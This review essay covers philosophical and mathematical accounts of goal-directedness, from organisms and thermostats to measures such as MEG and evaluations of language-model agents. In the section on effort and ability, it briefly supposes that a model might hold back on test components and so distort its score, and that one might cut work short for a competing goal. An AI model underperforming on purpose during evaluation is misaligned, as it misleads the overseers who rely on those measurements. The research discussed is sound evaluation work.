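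More specific goals are temporary attractors within it. Barandiaran and Rama compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, which changes shape as the ball moves. A valley in the blanket guides the ball until it arrives, and then another valley forms. Thirst, for example, stops guiding behaviour after a drink.

These goals are nested, so each one is a means to another. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can get the drink from the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop or a café. If the refrigerator is empty, the guest tries the next place. The search for ginger ale fails only if none of these places has any, and then the guest has to find another way to achieve the goal the drink served.

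Failure must therefore change what the system does next. Someone who misses a target with a dart may adjust the next throw, try another method or give up. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same programme for ever does none of these, and Barandiaran and Rama deny that its behaviour is goal-directed. The system must also have had the goal when the behaviour began. If someone out walking happens upon a 50-euro note, the walk was not directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is.

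They test the account on an error that Piaget described in infants between 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the error more persistent. Infants make it less often when they search standing up instead of sitting.

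If the goal were just the place the infant's hand ends up, reaching for A would be a success. Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant's goal is to find the toy, and that a habit of reaching no longer serves that goal. This is a natural reading, but it requires identifying the goal independently of the reach, and they offer no mathematical test for doing so. The goal of maintaining a web of habits can also conflict with that of maintaining the organism. For example, a smoker's routines can sustain one another for decades while they damage the body.

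### Upkeep and change

In *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Cuciniello (2026) reaches different verdicts on what two versions of the approach have achieved. The minimal version covers an organism that keeps a stable organisation. The regulative version adds control systems that change the organisation and is meant to cover development.

Any defense of the minimal version has to answer the philosopher Thomas Teufel's argument that no whole can be the cause and effect of itself. If a whole is nothing more than its parts, it becomes a different whole when its parts change. The whole on Monday affects its parts, and by Tuesday new molecules have replaced some of them, so one whole has caused another, which is ordinary mechanism. If instead the whole is the same on both days, it is an effect of its own effects. If it is something more than its parts, the account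 is no longer mechanistic.

Cuciniello replies that the whole consists of relations between constraints. Every ribosome in the simplified cell may be replaced over time, but ribosomes still make enzymes, enzymes still make the membrane, and the membrane still holds in the materials for ribosomes. The whole stays the same because these relations persist, and nothing acts on the parts except other parts. This also answers the biologists James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who object that some particular part, such as a gene or a neuron, always does what people credit to the whole organism. Cuciniello's reply describes the network as a single block and leaves out the order of events. *A Matter of Time* objects to leaving time out, because constraints act, decay and recover at different speeds, and the loop exists only as these events unfold.

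Cuciniello concludes that the minimal version reconciles purpose with mechanism, but only for maintenance. When an animal loses a kidney, for example, the other one grows and the pattern survives. But much of the pattern disappears when a caterpillar becomes a moth, and it is hard to say what has maintained itself.

In 2024 Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings offered an answer for the regulative version, which Cuciniello examines. They define development as a regulated change in the number or types of an organism's functions. In their view, a tadpole maintains itself at every stage, and its goal at any time is its current organisation, not becoming a frog. This avoids goals that lie in the future, but it does not explain why a tadpole that is maintaining itself should dismantle its gills and tail. Supporters can point to a continuous chain of causes from each stage to the next. But such a chain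 need not preserve any particular structure or function, so it does not show what self the tadpole maintains.

The philosopher of biology Laura Nuño de la Rosa objected in 2010 that early embryos do not maintain themselves as wholes. In vertebrates, she argued, the first cell divisions depend mainly on what happens within each cell, and the embryo becomes fully integrated only much later. Bich and Skillings reply that development begins when cells come together as one integrated organism, rather than with the egg.

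The reply is consistent but awkward for Driesch's experiment. If a two-cell sea urchin embryo is not yet one organism, its recovery is not an organism maintaining itself, and the approach does not cover the example that began the debate. Cuciniello suggests treating the whole life cycle as the organised system, which would include the embryo. But the system that maintains itself would then extend beyond any single embryo.

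Rama, Barandiaran's co-author, argues separately that development needs its own theory, because what an organism needs to survive at one stage does not explain why it moves on to the next or where the sequence leads. Cuciniello defends the approach by arguing that upkeep and development are hard to separate. For example, a salamander regrowing a limb repairs itself through a sequence of changes much like those of development. This weakens the case for two theories, but it does not explain the direction of the sequence.

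The approach also has difficulty with control systems. In the bacterium *E. coli*, regulatory proteins switch the metabolism to suit the available sugars. Such regulators work partly independently of the processes they control, so the organism's current self-maintaining loop does not determine how they ought to respond. Supporters sometimes say that the regulators evolved to respond as they do, but then natural selection would set the goals, and the approach would depend on the history it was supposed to do without.

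Cuciniello's tentative solution is that organisms help to direct their own evolution, so that the loop of self-production runs through many generations. This might explain where the regulators' standards come from. But it would also make the lineage the system that produces itself, so supporters would have to show why the resulting goals belong to the individual tadpole.

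## Goals as interpretations of behaviour

In the accounts so far, a goal is something in the system itself. On another view, having a goal means being usefully describable by an observer as having one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances an observer can take. In the physical stance, the observer predicts a system's behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. In the intentional stance, the observer ignores the parts, treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot trace the currents in its chips, but can predict that it will protect its queen.

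*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) summarises Dennett's criterion, which is that we should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance gives us better predictions than the physical stance. This makes goals depend partly on the observer. Someone who could calculate every current in the chess computer would gain nothing from the intentional stance, so a fair comparison has to limit what the observer knows or can compute. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure for artificial agents, is based on one such comparison. Okasha notes that Dennett also denied that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and goals and behaving as if one had them.

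### States as beliefs

Some of Dennett's successors ask whether an interpretation in terms of beliefs is consistent, rather than whether it improves predictions. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) describe a machine by a set of states and a rule that gives the probabilities of its next state, given its current state and an input. An interpretation map assigns each state a belief, which is a probability distribution over something hidden from the machine. The interpretation is consistent if each input moves the machine to a state whose belief is the previous belief, revised by Bayes' theorem to account for that input.

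One of their machines receives a series of heads and tails and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins, equally likely at first, is producing the series. If the first coin lands heads two times in three and the second does so one time in three, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2^d to 1. When d is 2, the machine's belief in the first coin is 4/5. But nothing in the machine determines the biases. If the coins instead land heads three times in four and one time in four, the odds are 3^d to 1, and the same state represents a belief of 9/10. Both interpretations satisfy Bayes' theorem at every step. The inputs need not even come from a coin, because the test does not depend on the machine's real surroundings.

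The condition can also be too strict. Bayes' theorem allows only one revised belief for a given starting belief and input, so if a machine can jump from one state to any other on the same input, all those states must carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every jump in a finite machine has a nonzero probability, the machine has only trivial interpretations, in which its beliefs never change. A one-in-a-billion fault could thus rule out every nontrivial interpretation of a nearly perfect counting device. Living cells are noisy, so a theory of this kind needs a version for approximate inference, which Virgo and colleagues expect to be possible.

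### Outputs as optimal actions

Biehl and Virgo add goals using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which an agent chooses an action at each step without seeing the true state of its world. The hidden state and the action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

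The system is a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its present state. It can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions:

1. The beliefs assigned to its states change with each input as Bayes' theorem requires, given the action it has just taken.
2. In every state, its output is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

In their example, the hidden world has two states, and the machine's own state is a number m between 0 and 1. We read m as the probability that the world is in state 1. The machine produces action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0, so it produces action 1. According to the decision problem, the world is then equally likely to move to state 1 or state 2, and observation 1 has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If observation 1 arrives, Bayes' theorem gives state 1 a probability of

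(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

For this input and range of states, the machine replaces m with 15/(6m + 20) − 0.5, which also gives 0.25, so it switches to action 2. If observation 2 comes next, both methods give about 0.11, and the machine returns to action 1. The machine's rule is arithmetic and has no term for a belief or a world.

The decision problem and its solution come from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik on discounted costs. Biehl and Virgo list the payoffs as rewards, but the machine's outputs make sense only if the payoffs are costs. Action 1 then loses 4 units in state 1 and gains 4 in state 2, while action 2 loses nothing in state 1 and gains 3 in state 2. Over a single step, action 1 is better when m is below 0.2. Sondik's policy also accounts for later steps and switches actions at 0.1188.

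The machine never receives these payoffs, which exist only in the interpretation. So Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean the machine together with a POMDP that it solves, not the machine alone.

### Many readings of one system

A simple thermostat shows how easily readings multiply. Suppose it registers whether the room is cold or warm, and heats only when the room is cold. Each of these readings meets both conditions:

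| What the thermostat believes | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Heating usually warms a cold room, and a warm room usually stays warm | A warm room at little cost in fuel |
| A cold room usually warms up unless one heats it, and a warm room usually cools by itself | A cold room at little cost in fuel |
| Heating has no effect on the room | To heat when the room is cold and not when it is warm |

The second reading attributes to the thermostat beliefs that get the physics backwards, and a different goal that compensates for them. The third works for any deterministic machine. It assumes a hidden world whose states copy the machine's own, and a reward for doing whatever the machine does in each state.

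Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's internal dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open the possibility that a wider context could, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. Relying on that context would bring back the system's history, which Nagel's system-property view left out.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's outward behaviour, which may be random. They represent this behaviour as a transducer, which gives an output with certain probabilities, receives an input, and then becomes a new transducer for later steps. They connect the transducer to a teleo-environment, an imagined world that also produces a success signal the system does not receive. If no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that world, an observer may attribute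 the world and the goal of succeeding in it to the system.

Every system has at least one such reading. If success is certain whatever the system does, for example, all behaviour is equally good. Requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one rules out this trivial reading, but McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system also meets this stricter requirement. For any such system, one can imagine a world in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. For a stone that never moves, this is a world in which moving would prevent it from achieving its goal. Random behaviour never meets the requirement, because its chance of success is an average over deterministic alternatives, and an average cannot be higher than all of them.

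McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) remark in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, that these results cast doubt on any attempt to distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour alone. They regard the variety of readings as a strength, since one chooses both whether to adopt the intentional stance and how to apply it. They also admit that their framework omits a central part of Dennett's idea, which is that the stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The stone's reading, for example, passes a test of consistency but would fail Dennett's criterion of predictive gain. To state the goal, one must first list everything the stone does, so the goal predicts nothing that the list did not.

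The framework also gives an unexpected rule for how attributed beliefs should change. Suppose that on the first step a system either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and enters situation X, or fails and enters situation Y, and it cannot tell which. Action A would bring success in X, and action B in Y. By Bayes' theorem, X is nine times as likely as Y. But in X the system has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Choosing A therefore leaves the probability of at least one success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1, so the system should act as if it were certainly in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the system updates both on its observations and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. Interpreting the system so that success can happen only once restores ordinary Bayesian updating.

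Even this rule can fail when memory is limited. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether the first has gone by. Any fixed choice fails, because the driver either takes the first exit or misses both. The best the driver can do is turn off at random half the time, which succeeds in one case in four. After the first exit, an updated belief would make turning off for certain the right choice, but the driver still chooses at random. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may eventually help to separate natural interpretations from contrived ones.

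### The free energy principle

The internal model principle in control theory is, roughly, that a regulator must contain a model of the disturbances it fully cancels. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) links this kind of model to the interpretation maps of Virgo and colleagues. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a broader claim about systems that keep themselves in a steady state. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the intuition behind it is that a system can maintain such a state against disturbances only if its internal states in some sense model what is outside.

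The leaking tank illustrates the first step of the argument. With some random splashing added, its equation becomes

dV/dt = −0.1(V − 50) + noise

In the long run, the volume follows a bell curve with mean 50 litres and variance σ². The surprisal of a volume is the negative logarithm of its long-run probability, so rare volumes have high surprisal. The slope of the surprisal at V is (V − 50)/σ². The volume's average rate of change is therefore −0.1σ² times that slope, and the tank can be described as moving towards less surprising volumes, as if it expected to hold 50 litres. The same kind of change of variables made Bertalanffy's young animal seem to aim at its final length.

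The second step introduces a boundary called a Markov blanket. It consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Given the state of the blanket, the inside and outside are statistically independent. Each blanket state then goes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over what is outside, so one can pair the two and read the internal state as a belief about the outside. The free energy is

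F = surprisal + gap

where the gap measures how far this belief is from the actual distribution of external states, given the blanket. Despite its name, F is not a physical energy, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out. Lowering F can mean improving the belief, as in perception, or making the sensory states less surprising by acting on the world.

Some supporters of the principle use it to grade kinds of teleology by how far into the future a system's implied model extends. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature is at the bottom of the scale, since its present temperature and surroundings determine what happens next. They also place natural selection near the bottom, because it acts on existing organisms without comparing possible futures. Animals whose models include the consequences of their own possible actions rank higher. Such an animal minimises expected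 free energy, which is how undesirable an action's outcome is expected to be, minus the information the action is likely to provide. Someone with a hot cup of tea might add milk to avoid a burn, or take a small sip to find out how hot it is.

This scale gives a reason to distinguish the tea from the tea drinker. It is less helpful for an embryo, which gives no sign of comparing possible futures. Using it also requires an independent way to establish what model a system has. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey and seem to study the route beforehand. Okasha describes experiments indicating that the spider simply responds from moment to moment to whether it can see horizontal lines. An observer relying on the detours alone would credit it with a much deeper model than it needs.

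### Does the mathematics support the reading?

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) identify several gaps in Friston's 2013 derivation. One concerns the Markov blanket, which some works define by the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, and others by their statistical independence given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that meet each definition without meeting the other. Their counterexamples also show that a central step, which rewrites the system's motion as a descent on free energy, can fail even when both definitions hold. Some of the equations hold if certain interactions are assumed to vanish, but in one such version the sensory states no longer affect the internal states directly, so it is doubtful whether they are still sensory.

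Another objection is to Friston's inference that the belief matches the true distribution because the slope of the gap between them must be zero. A constant gap also has zero slope, however large it is, so an internal state could be paired with a badly mistaken belief without affecting the equations.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that the theory applies only where both kinds of blanket condition hold, and concede that early versions did not make this explicit. They offer two ways to handle the gap between the belief and the true distribution. One is to define the belief as the true distribution, which makes the inference exact but leaves the belief's form unspecified. The other is to choose a convenient form for the belief, such as a bell curve, and interpret the system as approximating approximate inference. The size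 of the gap then does not matter as long as it is roughly constant, though they grant that nothing guarantees this. They add that the states carrying the beliefs are averages, so the inference appears only on average, not in what the system does at a given moment.

The reply defends the principle by weakening its claims about any particular system. If one defines the belief as the true distribution, the system cannot be wrong about its surroundings, but systems that pursue goals often make mistakes. If anything in a suitable steady state can be read as approximating inference, the reading does not distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023), which applies the principle to conscious experience, grants that nobody outside can verify the description while the blanket is intact, because they can observe only the blanket states. The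 steady-state assumption also makes the principle hard to apply to development, because a developing organism such as a tadpole is changing into a different form.

Biehl and colleagues limit their criticism to one formulation of the general idea. They note that newer formulations differ from it, and that their objections do not affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Such a model can be a good hypothesis about a brain, but researchers cannot derive it from the brain's existence and have to test it against rivals.

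### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha considers whether statements that attribute goals report objective facts, express a human bias, or serve as useful heuristics. He reaches a different conclusion in each of three biological contexts.

Okasha suspects that the traditional examples of goal-directedness, such as embryo development, the regulation of body temperature and migration, have little in common except the reaction they provoke in us. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help us explain how a salmon finds its stream, and psychological studies suggest that from an early age people see purposes where there are none. Goal-directedness may therefore be something we project onto nature, unless these processes turn out to share an inner mechanism.

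The second context is research on animal minds, where "goal-directed" means that a mental representation of the outcome helps to cause the behaviour. In one test, devised by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for a reward and then make the reward unattractive. If the rat presses as before, Dickinson counts the behaviour as habit. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do have goals in this sense, and that it would be arbitrary to accept inner representations in humans while ruling them out in all other species. He allows that Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line between real and "as if" goals. But there can still be clear cases on both sides, and the *Portia* spider's apparent planning is a clear case of bias.

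In the third context, evolutionary biologists describe organisms as agents trying to survive and reproduce. They might say that a rat kills its malformed young because it does not want to waste resources on them. Okasha defends this as a heuristic because it depends on a fact about the whole organism that talk of functions leaves out. We can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose, but each trait can have a function without it.

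An organism's behaviour can serve conflicting goals. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* forages normally by day but climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where it may be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke must enter to complete its life cycle. Foraging helps the ant survive and climbing endangers it, so a biologist who treats the ant as a single agent will misunderstand its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues' framework would not reveal the conflict, because if the ant's behaviour is deterministic, one can imagine a world in which foraging by day and climbing at night is the only optimal behaviour.

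## Measuring goal-directedness in artificial agents

By Dennett's criterion, a system is an agent if treating it as one improves predictions of what it will do. Measuring this improvement requires comparing predictions based on a supposed goal with predictions that assume no goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how much better a supposed goal predicts an agent's actions than giving every available action the same probability.

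### From a goal to a score

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A utility function represents the agent's supposed goal by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for those it supposedly prefers.

A utility function alone predicts only how a perfect agent would behave, but an agent can also pursue a goal imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility (the average utility a policy achieves) that an agent could reach. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which reaches that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Suppose one of three actions has a utility of 1 and the other two have a utility of 0. To reach an expected utility of 0.8, a policy must choose the best action 80 per cent of the time. The maximum entropy policy then chooses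 each of the others 10 per cent of the time, because they have equal utility.

MEG compares the best of these policies with the uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log m(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, n is the number of available actions, and m is a maximum entropy policy, which gives action a the probability m(a | s) in situation s. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, E averages over what happens when the agent follows π, and the maximum picks the m that predicts best. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

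Take a single choice between an action with utility 1 and an action with utility 0, and let q be the probability that the agent picks the better one. Its expected utility is then also q. Only one policy earns exactly q, so the best prediction matches the agent's own probabilities, and

MEG = q log(q/0.5) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.5)

For q = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.368. The table also gives β, the "rationality parameter" of the best-predicting policy. That policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × utility).

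| How often the agent picks the better action | β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0.693 |
| Nine times in ten | 2.20 | 0.368 |
| Eight times in ten | 1.39 | 0.193 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| One time in ten | −2.20 | 0.368 |
| Never | −∞ | 0.693 |

The top score is 0.693, the natural log of 2, which means that the prediction based on the goal assigned the agent's choice twice the probability that a uniform guess did. Over ten choices with this score, the ratio is 1,024 to 1.

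The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half, so an agent that always picks the worse action scores as high as one that always picks the better. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad results are no more likely to be an accident than consistently good ones. They mention that the score could be made negative whenever the agent does worse than a random policy, but they leave out this correction for simplicity. Without it, the mutant bacterium that swims away from sugar would score as high for sugar as an equally consistent normal one. A high score therefore shows that the outcome matters to the behaviour, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

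### What the score depends on

Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. A simpler method would fix β at 1. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, with utilities of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, the average log probability of its actions would be −0.13. Doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018, so the mouse would look more goal-directed just because the units had changed.

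MEG is zero for any outcome that the agent cannot affect. Its upper limit is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each, so it grows with the length of the task. Ten separate two-option choices, each made correctly 80% of the time, add up to 1.93 nats, nearly three times the score of a single perfect choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal. MEG is a poor guide to which of two agents pursues its goal more strongly, unless both face the same task.

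Often the utility function to test is unknown, so MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of candidates and take the highest score that any of them achieves. If the only outcomes are cheese and no cheese, there are three candidates, since the units of utility don't matter: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. But if the utility function may refer to the actions themselves, any deterministic agent can get the maximum score, like a stone that is assigned the goal of never moving. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by restricting utility to chosen variables, such as the agent's position. They add that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative, because the text is its action.

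### The algorithm and its results

A Markov decision process is like the POMDPs of the previous section, except that the agent can see the true state of its world. A good action may pay off only later, so the prediction has to take the future into account. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, where the value Q of an action is simply its expected utility. At earlier steps,

Q(s, a) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ(s′, a′)) ]

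where U is the utility at the present step and the sum covers every action a′ available in the next state s′. The second term is the value of arriving in s′ for an agent that will go on choosing with the same degree of randomness. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ).

The algorithm then compares the agent's expected utility with that of the predicted policy. If the agent's is higher, β is too low, and if it is lower, β is too high. For the agent that is right nine times in ten, β = 0 predicts an expected utility of 0.5, so the algorithm raises β until the prediction reaches 0.9. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this search finds the best β. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This joint search can stop short of the best fit, so its result is a lower bound.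 Both versions require running other policies in the agent's environment, so recordings of the agent's behaviour are not enough.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithm in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it one square towards the edge. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a certain share of random moves:

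| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward | MEG for a fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30 per cent | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50 per cent | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90 per cent | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random. But although the agent was following the true reward nine times in ten, that reward explains less than a tenth as much as a fitted function does. A likely reason is that maximum entropy policies make mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG therefore depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

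In another experiment, set in CliffWorld, the agent always acted optimally while the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four, while the score for a fitted function stayed between 32 and 36. A smaller example shows why an easier goal tends to lower the score. If two of three actions are equally good, the best prediction gives each of those two a probability of one half, and an agent that always takes the first scores log 1.5, or 0.405. With a utility function that rewards only the first action, the same agent scores log 3, or 1.099. Similarly, the CliffWorld agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function with a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

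### Would the behaviour change?

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will block the flow of water. If we treat its size as a choice between fitting and not fitting, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for stopping the water is log 2, the highest possible score. The example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposed an earlier test that excludes the rock. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The rock doesn't qualify because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

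The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse ends up on the side it aims for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Aiming right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and aiming left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start aiming left. It should also aim left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side.

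Such experiments can also separate means from ends. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse whose only goal is cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. MEG cannot make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence an outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome, when any utility function over each is allowed.

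If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so under the causal test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They reach the same conclusion about a policy produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The policy is fixed once training ends and generally fails the test, while the training process passes. This conflicts with Nagel's view that goal-directedness is a present property of the system itself. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass without its maker, since it found new settings after the operator reversed a connection. A language model may also pass, even though its parameters are fixed, because someone can describe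 the change to it in words.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave. The same causal model can contain an agent with these labels and none without them. The test also gives only a yes or no answer. They concede that MEG covers only the situations an agent actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest combining the two approaches by computing MEG under experimental changes like those Kenton and colleagues use.

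### Effort and ability in language models

An agent can also get a low score because it lacks the skill to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with its own abilities. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

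Suppose that towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and two models both build 16-centimetre towers. One measures blocks well enough that it could have reached 17 centimetres, so its score is 1/2. The other measures badly and could not have done better than 16, so its score is 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's full ability by splitting each task into parts and testing the model on every part separately. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model could measure any number of times. A separate test recorded how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block when that was its only task. Everitt and colleagues then simulated 10,000 towers with errors of that size to estimate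 how well the model would do if it estimated heights as accurately in the full task.

In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or actually build such towers despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and dated from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how current models would score.

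Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably repeat the measurements, but did not. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models at planning and building together, which lowered its score.

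A long conversation can also make a model perform worse. Everitt and colleagues checked for this by leading the Gemini models through all the parts in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length could not fully explain their weaker results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

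The method assumes that models try their hardest on the separate parts. If a model holds back there too, it will appear less able than it is, and its score will be too high. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training favoured short answers may have stopped measuring to finish quickly, which would be a sign of a competing goal.

Asking models about their motivation does not separate effort from ability so well. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were stable, and when a model had to choose between two tasks, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41, accounting for roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in quality. But they broke down into two factors,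 wanting to do a task and being able to do it, which correlated at 0.66. A high rating may therefore partly reflect the model's ability. Better evidence comes from prompts that called a task meaningless, which reliably reduced effort and quality even though the task and the model's abilities stayed the same.

### Looking inside the model

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The model saw a map of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

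To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers then calculated the best move on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

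The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The share was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls, where two of the four possible moves are often equally good, and 37.4 per cent in mazes, where there is usually only one good move. Some of the agreement may therefore be due to chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which is odd if the model was acting on the grid as reconstructed. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred position to a single square. They could change the model's moves through its internal activity only by altering all its layers at once.

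Arghal and colleagues ran their simplest experiment without a probe. They put a key in a grid that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. It had the map and the ability it needed, but something other than the stated goal still influenced its route. They suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having.

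### What a definition still lacks

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. Researchers can already measure how long a task an AI system can complete. By May 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take skilled humans about sixteen hours. But this measures success without defining a goal or a belief. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes that researchers still lack definitions of these terms precise enough to let them measure either.

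Levine describes two candidate accounts of goal-directedness. In the first, an agent has beliefs about the world and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In the second, which comes from the free energy principle, an agent's goal is a probability distribution over what it will observe. For example, a creature that expects a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Setting utility equal to the logarithm of probability translates between the two accounts, except that a utility maximiser values information only for its usefulness.

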